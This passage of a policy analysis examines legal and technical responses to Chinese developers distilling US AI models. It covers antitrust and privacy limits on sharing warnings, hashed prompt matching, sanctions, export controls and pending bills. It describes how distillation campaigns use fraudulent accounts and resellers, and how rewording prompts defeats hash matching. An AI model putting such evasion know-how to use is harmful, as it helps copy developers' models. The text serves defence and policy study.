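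As of August, xAI was not a member of the Forum, although the September advisory lists its Grok models among those that DeepSeek and Moonshot distilled. Routing services such as OpenRouter aren't members either, though they often hold the only record of which customer sent a request. CNAS wants the Forum to admit both xAI and the routing services, and it expects the services to cooperate because they can't do business without access to American models. The Forum said in February that it would try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

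### Why antitrust law worries the companies

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors may exchange information, but not to fix prices or divide up customers. The American Action Forum, a think tank, cites the Justice Department's recent settlement with Agri Stats, which gathered data from meat processors. Agri Stats had allegedly circulated sensitive information that enabled the processors to raise prices and reduce output.

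A warning about distillation can be sensitive in the same way. Suppose OpenAI tells Anthropic that one customer has opened 400 accounts and sends two million requests a day. Anthropic learns that the customer may be a distiller, but also how much the customer buys from OpenAI. If both companies close the accounts and the customer turns out to be an ordinary software firm, it could sue them for agreeing to boycott it.

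Just Security argued in May that narrow sharing, for example of the signatures of fraudulent account networks, would probably survive an antitrust lawsuit. A court would apply the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Because the outcome depends on the facts of each exchange, cautious company lawyers will want to review each one, and a distillation campaign can change its accounts during the review. The companies also have less official guidance since the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a particular plan, but the answer often takes months.

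The law clearly allows some sharing, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have investigated campaigns with other companies' help. Antitrust is a bigger obstacle to fast, routine exchange among many companies than to an occasional call between two. Companies may also be using it as an excuse, since Just Security concedes that competition and personal rivalries could discourage sharing too.

### The cybersecurity precedent

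Companies had the same worry about sharing information on cyberattacks a decade earlier. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that "properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns". They reasoned that such information is technical and limited, and doesn't reveal prices. But a statement by two federal agencies doesn't stop states or private plaintiffs from suing, so 20 months later Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

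Under the 2015 Act, companies don't violate antitrust law when they share "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose. The Act permits this sharing despite any other law, including privacy statutes.

A stopgap measure keeps the Act in force only until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035 through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

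Renewing the Act wouldn't do much about distillation, because Congress wrote it for malware and break-ins, and a distiller usually needs neither. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service. Stolen API keys come closer to the definition because they are an ordinary security matter, and so, probably, is the method of exposing protected reasoning that OpenAI discovered in July. Companies can therefore share some signals under the Act today, but they can't be confident that it covers the more common ones, such as a repeated prompt template or a payment card that links several accounts.

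### Guidance and legislation since June

In June, CNAS asked the Justice Department and the FTC to extend their 2014 reasoning to distillation. By early August the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security, according to Just Security, and there is no public sign of any since. They are considering new general guidelines on collaboration and have asked for public comments on topics including information and data sharing. Even good federal guidance would leave some risk at state level, because state attorneys general have rejected bright-line safe harbours for information sharing and prefer to consider all the circumstances of an exchange, according to the legal alert *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*.

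The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bill introduced on 23 July with a Democratic and a Republican sponsor in each chamber, would give more durable protection. It would protect companies that share information or help each other against six kinds of AI security risk, including distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security. Just Security's article favours the bill, but its writers had drafted a similar proposal and advised the sponsors.

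The protection might be weaker than it looks, because a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively to address one of the listed risks. Stopping Moonshot also protects Anthropic's revenue, so a plaintiff could easily argue that security wasn't the only purpose. The limit to four countries is also awkward, because a company often doesn't know who is behind the first suspicious signal when it shares it.

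The bill would also allow companies to agree to delay new models, after notifying the Justice Department. Just Security explains that a company can make a new model harder to distil by releasing it only to trusted customers at first, but that this achieves little if a competitor sells a comparable model to everyone. Yet an agreement to hold back products is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent, and a court might condemn it without considering the benefits. Customers would wait longer for better models, and the companies would have less reason to hurry. Congress has a much stronger case for protecting technical warnings than coordinated delays, and it could protect only the warnings.

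Earlier in the year, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The exemption had not become law when Gold wrote in September.

### The Stored Communications Act

The second legal obstacle is the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law from 1986. It forbids companies that provide communications or computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of their customers' communications unless an exception applies. These companies also need an exception to give a government agency other customer records, such as names, payment details and network addresses, but not to give those records to another company.

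CNAS thinks it is unclear how the Act applies to sharing across the industry, and wants guidance to cover both account records and hashed prompts. The Act's text already seems fairly clear about records shared only with other companies, although a company's own privacy promises may still restrict sharing. Prompts and anything sent to the NSA are more difficult cases.

The most relevant exception lets a provider make disclosures necessary to protect its own "rights or property". It fits well if OpenAI gives the FBI a distiller's prompts as evidence of fraud against OpenAI. It fits less well if OpenAI gives the same prompts to Anthropic to help protect Claude, because the property at risk is then Anthropic's. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it shares warnings in order to receive them, or that Anthropic's answer will help it trace its own fraudulent accounts, but a cautious lawyer wouldn't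 want to be the first to test these arguments. Guidance would help, though CNAS notes that the agencies can only clarify the exceptions, not expand them.

The Act also allows disclosure with the customer's consent, which a developer could request in its terms of service. That might work for OpenAI's own customers, but it would be harder for Amazon because it has promised its cloud customers privacy.

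### How hashed signals would work

CNAS proposes a design meant to avoid disclosing prompts at all. Members of an industry forum, perhaps an expanded Frontier Model Forum, would put hashes of suspicious signals into a shared database. A hash is a short string computed from data. The same data always produces the same hash, and the only practical way to recover the data from a good hash is to guess the data and check. CNAS takes the idea from the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members share hashes of terrorist content so that each can quickly find and remove copies.

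Suppose a distiller sends OpenAI these two sentences, followed by a mathematics problem and its answer:

> Here is a problem and its answer. Write out the reasoning that leads to it.

OpenAI has to extract the part of the message that repeats and hash only that, because the next message will contain a different problem, which would change the hash of the whole message. Say the hash begins with 7c41e0 (an invented value). OpenAI puts it in the database, and Anthropic finds that a template in its own suspicious traffic produces the same hash.

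Anthropic now knows that somebody sent both companies exactly the same two sentences. It doesn't know who sent them to OpenAI or whether the sender did anything wrong. To find out whether a single campaign is responsible, the companies would have to compare other signals, such as payment details or when the accounts are active. If Anthropic had found no match, it would have learned practically nothing from the hash about what OpenAI's customer wrote.

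The distiller can escape by changing one word, since even a small edit produces a completely different hash. A looser method breaks each text into overlapping groups of three words and measures

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of groups in the two texts. $J$ is the number of groups they share, divided by the number of different groups in both texts together. For the request above:

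| Second request | Same exact hash? | Groups shared | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Yes | 13 of 13 | 1 |
| "thinking" instead of "reasoning" | No | 10 of 16 | 0.63 |
| "Explain how someone could get from this question to the solution." | No | 0 of 22 | 0 |

Companies can hash each group and compare the hashes without exchanging the text. This catches light edits but misses the last request, which asks for the same thing in new words. A distiller could have a cheap model reword the template for every account. To catch that, companies could compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. But someone with an embedding can sometimes reconstruct much of the text, which brings back the privacy problem that hashing was meant to solve.

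Sharing hashes works better for terrorist videos than for prompts. A propagandist wants people to see a particular video and can't alter it too much, whereas a distiller can reword a request freely as long as the answer is useful. Hashed prompts will therefore mostly catch careless distillers. Hashed payment cards may be more useful, because replacing a card is harder than rewording a prompt.

### False matches and privacy

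False matches would mostly come from innocent people who send the same text, since a good hash function almost never gives two different texts the same hash. Researchers run public benchmark questions on every leading model, and many developers copy their grading instructions from the same free software. Both practices look like a campaign spread over several companies. Before a company adds a hash to the database, it should check how many of its ordinary customers would match.

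If members banned accounts automatically after a match, a researcher could lose access to Claude, GPT and Gemini on the same day without learning why. Each company should therefore treat a match as a reason to investigate and make its own decision about the account. Deciding separately would also reduce the antitrust risk, because the companies could more easily deny that they had agreed on a boycott.

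Hashing protects a long prompt much better than a short identifier. IPv4 internet addresses, which are still in common use, have only about 4.3 billion possible values. A modern graphics card can hash all of them in seconds, so any member could work out which address a plain hash stands for. If OpenAI uploaded its whole customer list, Google could hash its own customers' email addresses, look for matches in the database, and learn which customers the two companies share. Members should therefore upload identifiers only for accounts they already have good reason to suspect. CNAS would deny legal protection for sharing personal information about legitimate users or commercial information unrelated to the threat.

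### What only the government can add

Even if the companies shared everything, they would see only the American end of a campaign. They might work out that 5,000 accounts belong together and use the same reseller, but not who paid the reseller. CNAS wants the NSA to tell the companies who is behind anonymous credentials, whether those people have links to the Chinese state, and which servers and businesses the transfer stations rely on. Such information could have helped OpenAI in July, when it could link only a core cluster of the accounts to Moonshot.

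The NSA already has a suitable channel in its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which shares threat intelligence with defence contractors, mostly in unclassified form. Unclassified sharing would suit AI companies, since few have the cleared staff or secure rooms that classified material requires. CNAS suggests that the government sponsor clearances for a small number of employees so that they can handle the classified intelligence. An unclassified tip can be useful even without the evidence behind it. For example, if the NSA told Anthropic that a group of servers belonged to a transfer station, Anthropic could check its own logs for traffic from them.

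CNAS wants CAISI, the AI centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to develop advice for smaller developers, such as World Labs and Chai Discovery, on checking customers, limiting usage and spotting anomalies. These developers may lack good defences of their own. The advice would have to leave out the details of detection methods, since distillers would read it too.

The third body, the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), was still a plan when CNAS wrote in June. The White House proposed it in July 2025, but according to FDD, an official said the following February that there was no timeline for it. Other industries already have such centres, which pass warnings between companies and government. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), for example, summarised the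 September advisory for the water sector two days after its release.

The AI-ISAC's slow start probably matters less for distillation than for other threats, because CNAS sees it as a general hub and would leave the fast exchange of distillation signals to industry. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his written testimony to a House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) argues that strengthening existing channels would be faster and more effective than creating new ones. He runs one of those channels and so has a stake in this argument, but the AI-ISAC's delay supports it.

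### What the government has delivered since April

The White House's April memorandum, NSTM-4, promised companies information, help with coordination, and best practices. The main visible result was the joint advisory in September. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) called it the government's most detailed public account of the problem. The advisory named StepFun, which Anthropic had not. But it came more than four months after the memorandum, and because it was public, the distillers could read it too. The NSA may have given companies faster and more specific warnings in private.

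The government has visibly done much less to keep its promise on coordination, since the obvious step would be antitrust guidance, which it has not issued. The best practices promised in April also seem to be at an early stage. The advisory made three recommendations, and in October two members of the House proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would direct NIST to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by foreign entities. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on. The sponsors would have had less reason to propose the bill if the promised best practices had been nearly ready.

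Companies also have to share information with the government, because the NSA can't investigate accounts it doesn't know about. The Center for Data Innovation points out that existing law provides no systematic way for the government and the targeted companies to share intelligence. H.R. 8283 would create a voluntary, confidential channel for model owners. Meserole asked in testimony for clarity about when the public could obtain information that a company had volunteered to an agency. Without that clarity, a company that reports a weakness in its model to the government risks revealing the weakness to future distillers.

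## Sanctions, export controls and prosecution

A company can close accounts and sue, but only a government can freeze a developer's assets, forbid other firms to supply it or send a reseller to prison. As far as the public record shows, the US government had done none of this over distillation by early December 2026. It already has several of the legal powers it would need, though some cover distillers less well than one might expect.

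### Why account bans barely change the sums

A campaign is profitable while $B > C + pF$, where $B$ is the value of the answers, $C$ is the cost of collecting them, $p$ is the chance of a penalty and $F$ is its size. In a hypothetical campaign, the answers are worth $50 million to the developer, and collecting them takes $4 million worth of tokens and 25,000 accounts at $40 each, or $1 million. The American company then gets much better at spotting fake accounts, so the developer has to buy five times as many.

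| Invented case | $C$ | $pF$ | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bans and no penalty | $5 million | $0 | $45 million |
| Each account bought five times | $9 million | $0 | $41 million |
| The same, with a 10% chance of a $100 million penalty | $9 million | $10 million | $31 million |
| The same, with a 50% chance of a $100 million penalty | $9 million | $50 million | −$9 million |

The bans multiply the developer's spending on accounts by five but reduce its profit by only 9%. To eliminate the profit, the bans would have to raise that spending to $46 million by making the developer buy each account 46 times. In a campaign of about six weeks, like the one Anthropic described in its June letter, the US company would have to ban every account roughly once a day.

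Bans can also lower $B$, because a developer loses time and answers while it replaces its accounts. The reported delay at Z.AI suggests this happens. But in the example, $B$ would have to fall by more than 80% before the developer gave up.

The chance of a penalty is the chance that somebody identifies the developer multiplied by the chance that the government then punishes it. For large campaigns the first is already fairly high, since Anthropic and the federal agencies have named eight developers between them. The second has so far been zero, and while it stays there, better detection won't make a penalty any more likely. In July a White House official publicly accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*), but no penalty had followed by December. If the developer in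 the example expects to be identified 90% of the time, the government would have to impose the $100 million penalty in nearly half of those cases to deter it.

$F$ also varies by developer. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and it sells cloud services around the world, so losing access to the American financial system would damage it severely. DeepSeek gives its weights away and has much less to lose abroad. But sanctions on Alibaba would also hurt its American shareholders and customers, so Washington is probably least willing to sanction the developers with the most to lose.

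### The Entity List

Once the Commerce Department puts a company on the Entity List, anyone who wants to send it goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence, and the department's default is to refuse. To list a company, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, according to IAPS. The September advisory would probably be enough. Officials had approved DeepSeek's listing by June, so a lack of evidence doesn't seem to be holding them back.

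Existing export controls, however, don't cover cloud computing or the API requests used for distillation. CNAS points out that even if the department listed Moonshot, Anthropic might still be free to answer its requests. American companies would have to screen their customers more carefully, though, and would worry about their reputations.

In practice, closing this gap would change less than it seems to, because Anthropic already refuses to serve Chinese developers. Their requests arrive under other people's names, and a legal ban on serving Moonshot wouldn't help Anthropic recognise them. A listing would have more effect on a foreign routing service that buys openly from American companies, because it would lose its business if they cut it off. CNAS wants to list the operators of transfer stations, as well as foreign routing services that check their customers poorly and that distillers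 have used.

Two of the accused developers were already on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The department listed SenseTime in 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs, and Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. If Anthropic is right that both were distilling Claude in 2026, then listing a company doesn't prevent it from distilling. It is harder to tell from these cases whether the threat of a listing can deter distillation, because neither company could have got off the list by leaving Claude alone.

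In November, the Commerce Department added Alibaba's subsidiary Apex to its export blacklist. It also listed six companies affiliated with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud business, on suspicion of diverting advanced chips to China. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* traces the Megaspeed case to an investigation that began in 2024. In May 2025, a year and a half before the listing, American officials asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. A distillation case could move faster because the victims already hold most of the evidence, so the November listings don't settle how long one would take.

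### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and then block property or prohibit transactions. It covers services as well as goods, so it could reach API access directly. CNAS wants an executive order, limited to adversarial distillation, that would authorise two measures:

- A services ban would forbid American cloud and AI companies to serve a named developer, but leave the rest of its business alone.
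- Full blocking would freeze the target's assets under American control and stop Americans from dealing with it, or with any company it owns at least half of.

CNAS proposes escalating through these two steps against Chinese developers, but fully blocking resellers from the start. A bank that handles dollars can't risk breaking American sanctions, so full blocking would reach well beyond American companies. It would also make it harder for a reseller to pay for thousands of accounts. President Trump has apparently issued no such order.

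CNAS is inconsistent about how much the order would achieve. It first argues that an order would overcome the limits of the Entity List, but later says that even IEEPA sanctions couldn't fully stop American companies from processing a blocked developer's requests unless Congress passed another law. The first claim looks right, because presidents have often used IEEPA to forbid Americans from providing services. But an order wouldn't help an American company identify which of its customers is Moonshot.

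Full blocking would create problems for American users of Chinese models too. Cursor, for example, built its coding model on Moonshot's weights. If the government blocked Moonshot, Cursor's lawyers would have to work out whether using weights released for free still counted as dealing in Moonshot's property. Just Security acknowledges this is a hard question and suggests officials issue general licences and give companies time to wind down their dealings. Cursor might also have a defence in the statute, which exempts "informational materials". Federal courts relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok in 2020.

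Just Security's March article proposes using another Treasury list, of Chinese companies in which Americans may not invest. That could matter to Zhipu and MiniMax, whose shares trade in Hong Kong. But the penalty is small if other investors are ready to replace the Americans. The Treasury put SenseTime on this list in December 2021, days before the company planned to sell shares in Hong Kong, and SenseTime found more Chinese investors and completed the sale before the end of the month.

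### Sanctions for stealing trade secrets

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act seems well suited to this problem. It requires the president to identify foreigners who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft poses a significant threat to national security or the economy. The president must then impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on them. The law also covers anyone who gave significant financial, material or technological support to the theft, which IAPS thinks is broad enough to include proxy services. Because the law covers those who benefited, it could apply to a developer that bought Claude's answers from a reseller without ever opening an account.

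All of this depends on whether a model's answers, taken together, are a trade secret, which no court has decided. IAPS itself calls treating them as one a novel interpretation. In a later memo, IAPS proposed that Congress declare that developers identified as attackers have engaged in activity connected to trade-secret theft. The government could then impose the sanctions without a court ruling, but Congress would be deciding a question that judges might well have answered the other way.

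The act has required the president to impose sanctions since January 2023, but the first designations came only in February 2026. The requirement covers only those the president identifies, so it has little force if the president identifies no one.

### Prosecution and private lawsuits

Breaking a company's terms of service isn't ordinarily a crime, so prosecutors need another offense to charge. CNAS suggests that getting access with fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud and may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and that handling the payments could be money laundering.

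The Supreme Court read the federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for a bribe hadn't violated the act, because he was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, a customer with a valid account doesn't violate the act by using a model's answers to train another. Using a stolen API key is a much clearer offence. Opening an account under a false name falls between the two. A prosecutor would argue that a developer in Beijing was never entitled to use Claude, since Anthropic doesn't sell it there.

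Arresting anyone is the bigger problem, because the United States has no extradition treaty with China and suspended its agreement with Hong Kong in 2020. Anyone indicted would still risk arrest when traveling to a country that extradites to the United States. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to individuals, so prosecutors might have someone to charge. For an AI researcher who wants to attend conferences abroad, the risk of arrest may be a stronger deterrent than a fine on the company.

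Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139, its name for a group that resold stolen OpenAI credentials, illustrates what a company can achieve in court without the government. Customers used the group's service, "oai reverse proxy", to make deepfake images of people without their consent, and the group routed the traffic through tunnels on Cloudflare, a legitimate network provider. A federal court in Virginia let Microsoft seize a website the operation relied on. But an American judgment is very hard to enforce against defendants in places such as Iran and Hong Kong.

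Seizing a website disrupts a reseller for a while, and the threat of exposure may frighten off some of its staff. But Microsoft had an unusually strong case, because the credentials were stolen and the images were repellent. It would be harder to sue a reseller that opens accounts under false names and pays its bills, and even harder to sue the developer behind it.

The most useful help against resellers would come from the governments of the places where they operate. When CNAS scanned the internet for the two software packages that transfer stations commonly use, it found them concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore. It wants American prosecutors to seek legal assistance there, and the Treasury to warn banks about transfer stations. Hong Kong seems unlikely to cooperate. Singapore's prime minister promised "very firm enforcement actions" in the Megaspeed affair, but only against companies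 that had broken Singapore's laws, so American officials would have to show that selling fraudulent accounts breaks those laws.

### The bills before Congress

H.R. 8283, the House bill, would create a public list of attackers and a procedure for punishing them. The U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026), which Senators Hagerty and Kim introduced in August, copies much of that bill but removes most of the discretion it allows. The Remote Access Security Act would address the gap in the Entity List by letting the Commerce Department regulate remote use of controlled items. CNAS expects this to cover AI answers as well as rented chips.

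| | H.R. 8283 | BLADE Act | Remote Access Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A committee of agencies votes on each attacker | Commerce must add every attacker it has identified within 210 days | Would make listings reach remote access |
| Blocking sanctions | The president may impose them | The president must impose them or issue a waiver | None |
| Progress | Left committee in April by 43 votes to 0 | Went to the Senate Banking Committee in August | Passed the House in January 2026 |

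Just Security prefers the discretion in H.R. 8283 for its bargaining value, but the BLADE Act also leaves some room for bargaining, because the president can issue a waiver by certifying to Congress that it is in the national interest and explaining why. In effect, H.R. 8283 lets the president spare DeepSeek by doing nothing, while the BLADE Act would make him justify that decision in writing. That requirement should make punishment somewhat more likely if the Commerce Department identifies attackers. The slow start of the trade-secret sanctions suggests that the department might not identify them.

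The BLADE Act has two flaws that its sponsors could fix fairly easily. First, it keeps H.R. 8283's broad definition of an attack, so if a French start-up broke an anti-training term, the president would have to block it or send Congress a waiver, just as he would for Alibaba. Second, it covers account sellers only if they are "persons of concern", meaning that they are based in or controlled from a country such as China or Russia, or that they extract models themselves. A Singaporean-owned reseller in Singapore that sells accounts to any buyer seems to fall outside the bill, although Singapore is one of the two places where CNAS found these businesses concentrated.

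The bill also has no procedure of its own for lifting sanctions from a developer that stops distilling. The developer would eventually drop off the bill's public list, which covers only attacks in the past year, but it would have to get its assets released through a waiver or whatever general procedures the Treasury offers.

IAPS suggests a lighter penalty for H.R. 8283 that would bar federal agencies from using any model made by an identified attacker, except for research and national security. The developers would lose little revenue, because few agencies were likely to pay for DeepSeek. But the ban would at least stop the government from helping to make distilled models respectable.

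None of the three bills seems to have become law. In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass H.R. 8283 and the administration to put the distillers on the Entity List (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). The BLADE Act was referred to committee on 5 August (GovInfo, *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, 2026), and there is no public sign of a vote since. The committee's chairman is one of the bill's sponsors (Office of Senator Andy Kim, *Senators Kim and Hagerty Lead Colleagues in Introducing Bill*, 2026), so his opposition can't be the reason.

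All three bills have little time left, because they will lapse if Congress hasn't passed them when its term ends on 3 January 2027. The sponsors can reintroduce the same text the next day, but the unanimous committee vote on H.R. 8283 will no longer count and the House will have to pass the Remote Access Security Act again. If the new Congress enacted the BLADE Act on 1 June 2027, the deadline for the first listings would be 28 December.

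The annual defence bill was the obvious way to avoid this, and Just Security had expected the House committee's export-control bills to be candidates for inclusion. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), relying on Bloomberg, reported that the bill contained three measures to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking machines, and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. The article mentioned none of the distillation bills.

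### Limiting what copied answers can be used for

Chip controls make it harder to turn copied answers into a strong model. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which gave them computing power without importing the chips. Johnson reports that the Commerce Department's new rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns and controls their customers. It also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the licences.

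The threshold is computing power equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A rough calculation shows what a developer could still do below it. Training a model takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and 750 of them working at 40% of that speed would do about $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ a day. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek's R1:

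| Training | Tokens | Operations | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the highest estimate for the February campaigns | 400 billion | $8.9 \times 10^{22}$ | 3.4 days |
| Pre-training the model underneath R1 | 14.8 trillion | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | about 4 months |
| A flagship that takes ten times as much pre-training | | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ | about 3.5 years |

The rule therefore has little effect on the step in which a student model learns from copied answers. It restricts a developer's ability to first build a base model good enough to benefit from those answers, and to run reinforcement learning afterward. A developer with a strong base model can keep fine-tuning it for some time, so the rule should constrain developers more with each new generation of models. The Business Times reports that Z.AI and Moonshot expect delays because of the rule. Alibaba says it is counting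 on chips of its own design to reduce the effect.

The rule won't deter anyone from distillation, because it applies to developers whether or not they distil. ByteDance reportedly forbids its researchers to distil rivals' models, yet it loses its overseas chips too. In the inequality, the rule lowers $B$, because copied answers are worth less to a developer that can't train a large model on them. But it may also raise $B$, because American data centres produce the answers, which makes distillation more useful to a developer short of chips. The first effect is probably larger for developers that train new base models, and the second for those that mostly refine old ones.

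### New names, retaliation and trade talks

Resellers can escape most penalties by starting again under a new name. CNAS reports that individual operators dissolve and re-form faster than American companies can close their accounts, and any government list would be slower still. The software is free, and a new server takes minutes to set up. CNAS suggests that the Commerce Department tell American companies to look closely at any new intermediary that shares staff, servers, payment channels or traffic patterns with a listed one. That would help, because a reseller probably can't replace its bank and staff as quickly as its name.

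Pressuring the marketplaces might be more effective. Many resellers find their customers on Taobao and Xianyu, which Alibaba owns. Alibaba can't dissolve and re-form to avoid a sanction, and it could remove the listings for Claude accounts. The United States could make this a condition for leaving Alibaba off the Entity List.

Beijing has promised to retaliate against any sanctions over distillation. Its Commerce Ministry threatened "all necessary measures" in July (Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026)) and "resolute countermeasures" in September. China's actions in June suggest what these might look like. After the United States expanded its list of Chinese military companies, China barred 46 American companies from some government procurement and cut ten off from certain Chinese goods with military uses. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs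 considers the procurement ban largely symbolic, because most of the 46 were defence contractors, but thinks the measures together create real supply-chain risks.

Beijing could retaliate more forcefully. Leland Miller, who sits on a US commission on economic relations with China, told Kharon, a sanctions research firm, that Beijing believes it has found an effective formula in "a much broader supply chain war". The companies that want action against distillers would probably not be the ones to lose, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell their models in China. Beijing would have to target American manufacturers that sell there or buy Chinese materials, even though nobody has distilled anything from them. The administration has to weigh those manufacturers' losses too, which the AI companies have no reason to do.

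Washington can also trade sanctions away in negotiations with Beijing. In March, IAPS described a rule that would automatically extend each Entity List entry to any company at least half owned by the listed firm. The rule would have been useful against developers that work through subsidiaries, but Washington had suspended it for a year in November 2025, in a truce under which Beijing suspended new controls on rare earth exports. The administration later held back DeepSeek's listing to avoid friction. The two presidents have now agreed to an official dialogue on AI, which gives the administration a further reason for delay. China's Commerce Ministry mentioned the agreement in a September statement in which it also threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

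The government can still take some tough measures during talks. The Commerce Department announced its chip rule in November, as Trump was about to leave for Asia. But the department could present that rule as a general control on chips, whereas to impose a sanction for distillation, the government has to name a Chinese company and accuse it of something Beijing denies.
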